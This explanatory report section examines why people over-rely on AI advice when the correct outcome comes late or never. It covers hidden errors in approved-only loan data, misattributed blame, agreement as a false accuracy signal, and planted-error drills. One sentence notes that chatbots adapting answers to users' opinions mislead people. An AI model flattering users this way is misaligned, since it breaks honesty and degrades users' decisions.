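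## What can be done when the right answer comes late or never?

People learn from experience when results arrive soon, show accurately whether a decision was right, and cover every kind of decision. Everyday use of AI tools often doesn't meet these conditions. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice take time to appear. Results can also depend on things other than the advice, as when a good job application fails because a stronger candidate applied. Some results never appear. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects a student and so never learns how that student would have done.

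People may learn very little from using an AI if they never see results. In another of Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments, none of the 128 students found out the correct answers. On the last question, the chatbot persuaded 90% of students when its four earlier answers had all been right, and 89% when they had all been wrong. Afterwards, students who had used the unreliable chatbot gave higher ratings than the others for how often it was wrong (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They seem to have noticed some of its errors without becoming harder to persuade.

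### Seeing only the approved loans

Suppose an AI assesses 100 loan applications:

| | Sound applications | Unsound applications |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | 54 | 6 |
| AI recommends refusal | 20 | 20 |

A lender follows an AI's recommendations on 100 loan applications and sees outcomes only for the 60 it approves. Borrowers repay 54 of those loans, so the AI seems to be 90% accurate. But half of the 40 refusals are mistaken, so its true accuracy is (54 + 20) ÷ 100 = 74%. The lender would have made just as many correct decisions by approving everyone.

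A less accurate AI can even look more accurate. Suppose a more cautious version approves only 40 of the same 100 applications, and 39 of those are sound. Its visible accuracy rises to 97.5%, but it refuses 35 sound applications and 25 unsound ones, so its true accuracy falls to 64%. Waiting longer won't correct the lender's impression, because the refused applicants never get a loan to repay.

When loan officers override some refusals, the lender learns a little, but the officers will probably choose the applicants who look safest, who may repay more often than the rest. Approving a random sample would be more informative. If the lender approved ten of the 40 refused applicants at random, about five would repay, which would suggest that the AI's refusals are right only about half the time. The other five would cost the lender money. In medicine, the same method could be unethical if it meant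 giving patients a treatment likely to harm them.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

When several decisions lead to one result, people also have to work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, where 26 people played a naval battle game. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, players divided their aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI recommended how many to use in defence, and another recommended how many to use in attack. Players could see the running score, but not which decisions had caused it.

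The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, while the defence AI tended to recommend launching several as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and attacked later instead, which made less difference to the score. Those who did change their defence often didn't switch to the best timing.

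Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong AI, but they inferred this from how people played and did not analyse players' answers to questions about each adviser's mistakes. They acknowledge that players may have delayed their attacks simply to keep more aircraft in reserve. The experiment also had no group with quicker or more detailed feedback, so it can't show that the delay caused the problem. Still, a doctor who uses one AI to read scans and another to choose doses would have similar trouble telling which was at fault if a patient recovered badly.

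### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Users who don't know the right answer can still compare the AI's answers with their own. Lu and Yin tested how this affects reliance by asking 301 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction before seeing a model's answer and another afterward, and never learned the outcome.

The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel sure about. Depending on the group, the model agreed with most people's answers in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but its accuracy was 70% in every group. Every group then saw the same advice on ten harder cases. People who had used the most agreeable model followed this advice more often than users of the least agreeable one. They also agreed more often with the advice that was wrong, and they rated their model as more accurate and trustworthy.

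The least agreeable model was potentially the most useful. Most people were right on 14 of the first 20 cases and wrong on six:

| | Model's correct answers where most people were right (14 cases) | Model's correct answers where most people were wrong (6 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% agreement | 14 | 0 |
| 40% agreement | 8 | 6 |

The model that always gave the majority's answer couldn't correct any of the majority's mistakes. The other model could correct all six, and its own errors were in cases where most people were already right and felt sure.

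Agreement can be a useful guide to a tool's accuracy when the tool's errors are independent of the user's. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of the yes-or-no cases they feel sure about. In those cases, the doctor will agree with a tool that is 90% accurate 74% of the time, and with one that is 60% accurate 56% of the time. The doctor could use the difference to pick the better tool. But a tool that makes exactly the same mistakes as the doctor will agree every time and still be wrong in one case out of five. Chatbots that adapt their answers to the user's opinions are especially likely to mislead people in this way.

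In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in 50% or 80% of them. People's reliance then depended on the stated accuracy, and their agreement with the model no longer made a reliable difference. Publishing an accuracy figure is therefore an easy partial remedy, as long as someone has the right answers for enough cases. However, He and colleagues warn that a figure from one set of cases may be unreliable when a tool is used on cases of a different kind. Users also can't tell from the figure which answers to reject.

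### How reliance can feed on itself

If people find errors only by checking, those who stop checking lose their main reason to start again. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores this by simulating 400 users who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. They learn whether an answer is right only by checking it. Accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker and overly favourable impression of the AI.

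Biswas's model also assumes that users become more willing to accept unchecked answers when they see colleagues do so. With hard tasks and a poor AI, strengthening this influence reduced the share of decisions in which users checked the answer from 29% to 0.2%. The decline was smooth, which would make it harder to notice in a real workplace. This modelled result depends on the assumption about colleagues. It shows one way a workplace could stop checking AI output but doesn't measure how often that happens.

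### Planting errors with known answers

An organisation that plants an error knows the right answer and can tell the user immediately. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The security officer learns at once whether they found it, and the airport records the results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) states that officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

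Planted tests may work mainly by making errors seem more common, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, students found more of the other Ts, with no reliable increase in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that students improved because Ts seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone. The tests mainly helped students find targets like those in the tests.

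Feedback on ordinary cases can make people less watchful. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, feedback after every case was associated with a stronger tendency to answer that no target was present. Users who keep learning that an AI was right may likewise stop looking for its mistakes, although searching an image is quite different from judging advice.

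*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve cancer detection compared with double screening, a simpler method in which two people examine each scan.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing AI users with deliberate mistakes. In its main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical mistake. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the software blocks the email and the doctor learns about the mistake. Doctors who keep missing errors could receive training. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend the drills when an email is urgent, and would never run them on live systems for controlling nuclear weapons.

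Hunter and colleagues describe a possible trial with about 150 medical students but did not run it, so their paper offers no evidence that the drills work. Like the drills, the debugging exercises in the study by He and colleagues relied on chosen examples of wrong advice, and users made less accurate decisions after doing them.

Planted errors could make people reject good advice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) added errors to an AI's output in a diagram-making task with 577 people. The error rate was 10%, 30% or 50%, and people who saw more errors used the AI less. An organisation could tell users exactly how many errors it had planted, so that they didn't count these against the AI. But if the tests work by making errors seem common, disclosing the number might make them less effective. Hunter and colleagues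 add that constant testing could make staff anxious or drive them to use unmonitored AI tools instead.

The planted errors must also look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) studied 83 airport security officers and found that about one in six projected threat images looked artificial. Threats were easier to find when they lined up oddly with the other items in the bag. This had a small effect on the airport's figures. Officers missed 11.7% of the planted threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that they would have missed 12.8% without this flaw. Planted AI errors could be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Hunter and colleagues suggest instructing a chatbot to give a false answer with a convincing explanation, but the resulting mistakes may differ from the ones it normally makes.

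A fair test needs correct answers as well as planted errors, since a doctor who rejects everything will catch every mistake. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking an AI's judgement in science, pairs a verified answer with a version that contains one known error. Organisations could test users in a similar way. Suppose two doctors each review 20 faulty drafts and 20 correct ones. The first rejects 16 faulty drafts and two correct ones, while the second rejects all 20 faulty drafts and 12 correct ones. A hospital that counted only missed errors would give the second doctor a perfect score.

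Rare tests are a poor measure of any one person's accuracy. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day would face about 12 drills in a 240-day working year. A doctor who catches 80% of errors has roughly a 79% chance of passing at least nine, but one who catches 60% still has a 23% chance. A hospital with 200 such doctors would have 2,400 results a year, enough to find the types of error that staff often miss.

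Planted tests can also give the lender's officers some practice in spotting mistaken refusals. The software could show them an old application from someone who repaid, with the AI's recommendation changed to "refuse". But a loan has a known result only if somebody approved it, so these applicants may differ from the people the AI actually refuses.

### Expert review of a random sample

Experts can review cases that have no available result, such as refused loan applications. The sample has to include cases in which users accepted the AI's advice. The experts should also reach their own answers before they see the AI's, or they may make the same mistakes as the users.

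An expert's answer can also be wrong. Suppose an expert and an AI are each right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and make their errors independently. They will disagree in 18% of cases, and the expert will be wrong in half of those. Telling users that the AI was wrong whenever the expert disagreed with it would therefore mislead them in half of the disagreements.

A second, equally accurate expert could review only the cases where the first expert disagreed with the AI. If the organisation counted the AI as wrong only when both experts rejected its answer, those judgements would be right about 90% of the time. The organisation would miss about a fifth of the AI's errors, and more if the experts tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

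Reviewing 400 cases at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, so most organisations could do it only occasionally. Reviews have exposed faults that ordinary records hid. The researchers in Seoul, for example, found that few of the hospital's alerts were appropriate. Their review examined the alerts and doctors' responses, but did not test whether showing doctors the findings would improve their decisions. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that a figure from such a review would change how much people rely on a tool.

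### Follow-up reports on past cases

When a result arrives months later, the doctor may have forgotten the patient. Software can send the doctor a report that shows the result beside the diagnoses made at the time. If several AI tools contributed, the report should show each tool's advice separately. Parakh and Feigh similarly recommend designs that show how much each decision contributed to the outcome.

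A hospital's report on a tool's accuracy leaves out patients whose results never reach the hospital. Suppose a tool wrongly rules out dengue in ten of 100 patients, and seven of those ten go to another hospital when they get worse. If the first hospital has results for everyone else, its report will show three errors in 93 cases, or about 3%, when the true rate is 10%. Hospitals can reduce this problem by sharing records or contacting patients, but both take staff time and require careful handling of private information.

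The evidence that feedback on correctness changes how much people rely on an AI comes from experiments in which users learned the right answers almost immediately. A report that arrives months later might have much less effect. In the antibiotic trial, regular emails comparing doctors with their colleagues reduced inappropriate prescribing. This supports sending doctors reports on their past decisions, but the trial didn't involve AI, and the emails covered whether doctors had followed prescribing rules, not how patients fared.

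### A record of the user's own accepted errors

A personal record could show how often a particular user accepts a tool's errors, which the tool's overall error rate doesn't. A doctor might learn, for instance, that they accepted nine of the AI's 12 known errors, and that seven of those nine involved children. They could then check the AI's advice about children more carefully. The record should also list correct advice that the doctor rejected, or the doctor may simply learn to distrust the tool.

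Such a record would grow slowly. Suppose a doctor uses a tool 500 times a year, it is wrong 5% of the time, and the doctor accepts 60% of its errors. That makes 15 accepted errors. If the hospital eventually discovers a third of them, the doctor will see five a year, too few to reveal much of a pattern. Planted tests and expert reviews could add cases, but these should be labeled separately because they aren't equally reliable.

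In a related test with AI users, Ma and colleagues' feedback session did not change overreliance, but it covered predictions that people had made alone. A record of the AI errors a user had accepted would address overreliance more directly, so it might work better. It might also fail, because people may follow an AI even when they have some sense that it is unreliable, as Jones and colleagues' students did with a chatbot. The AI could also change its behaviour according to the user's stated trust, but this too requires knowing the correct answers, which participants in the supporting experiment had just learned.

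### Questions that no one can settle

When nobody can know whether a particular piece of advice was right, as with an AI's recommendation to operate, a hospital could still test whether the tool helps patients on average. It could randomly assign similar patients to care with or without the AI's advice and compare the two groups' outcomes.

People may not agree on what a good result would be when the advice is about a quarrel or a political choice. Users can still check the factual parts of the advice, such as whether a chatbot has quoted a friend's message accurately or described a law correctly. An organisation could plant mistakes in those parts to see whether users check them. A user who catches every planted mistake has shown that they check facts carefully, but could still follow bad advice about whether to end a friendship.
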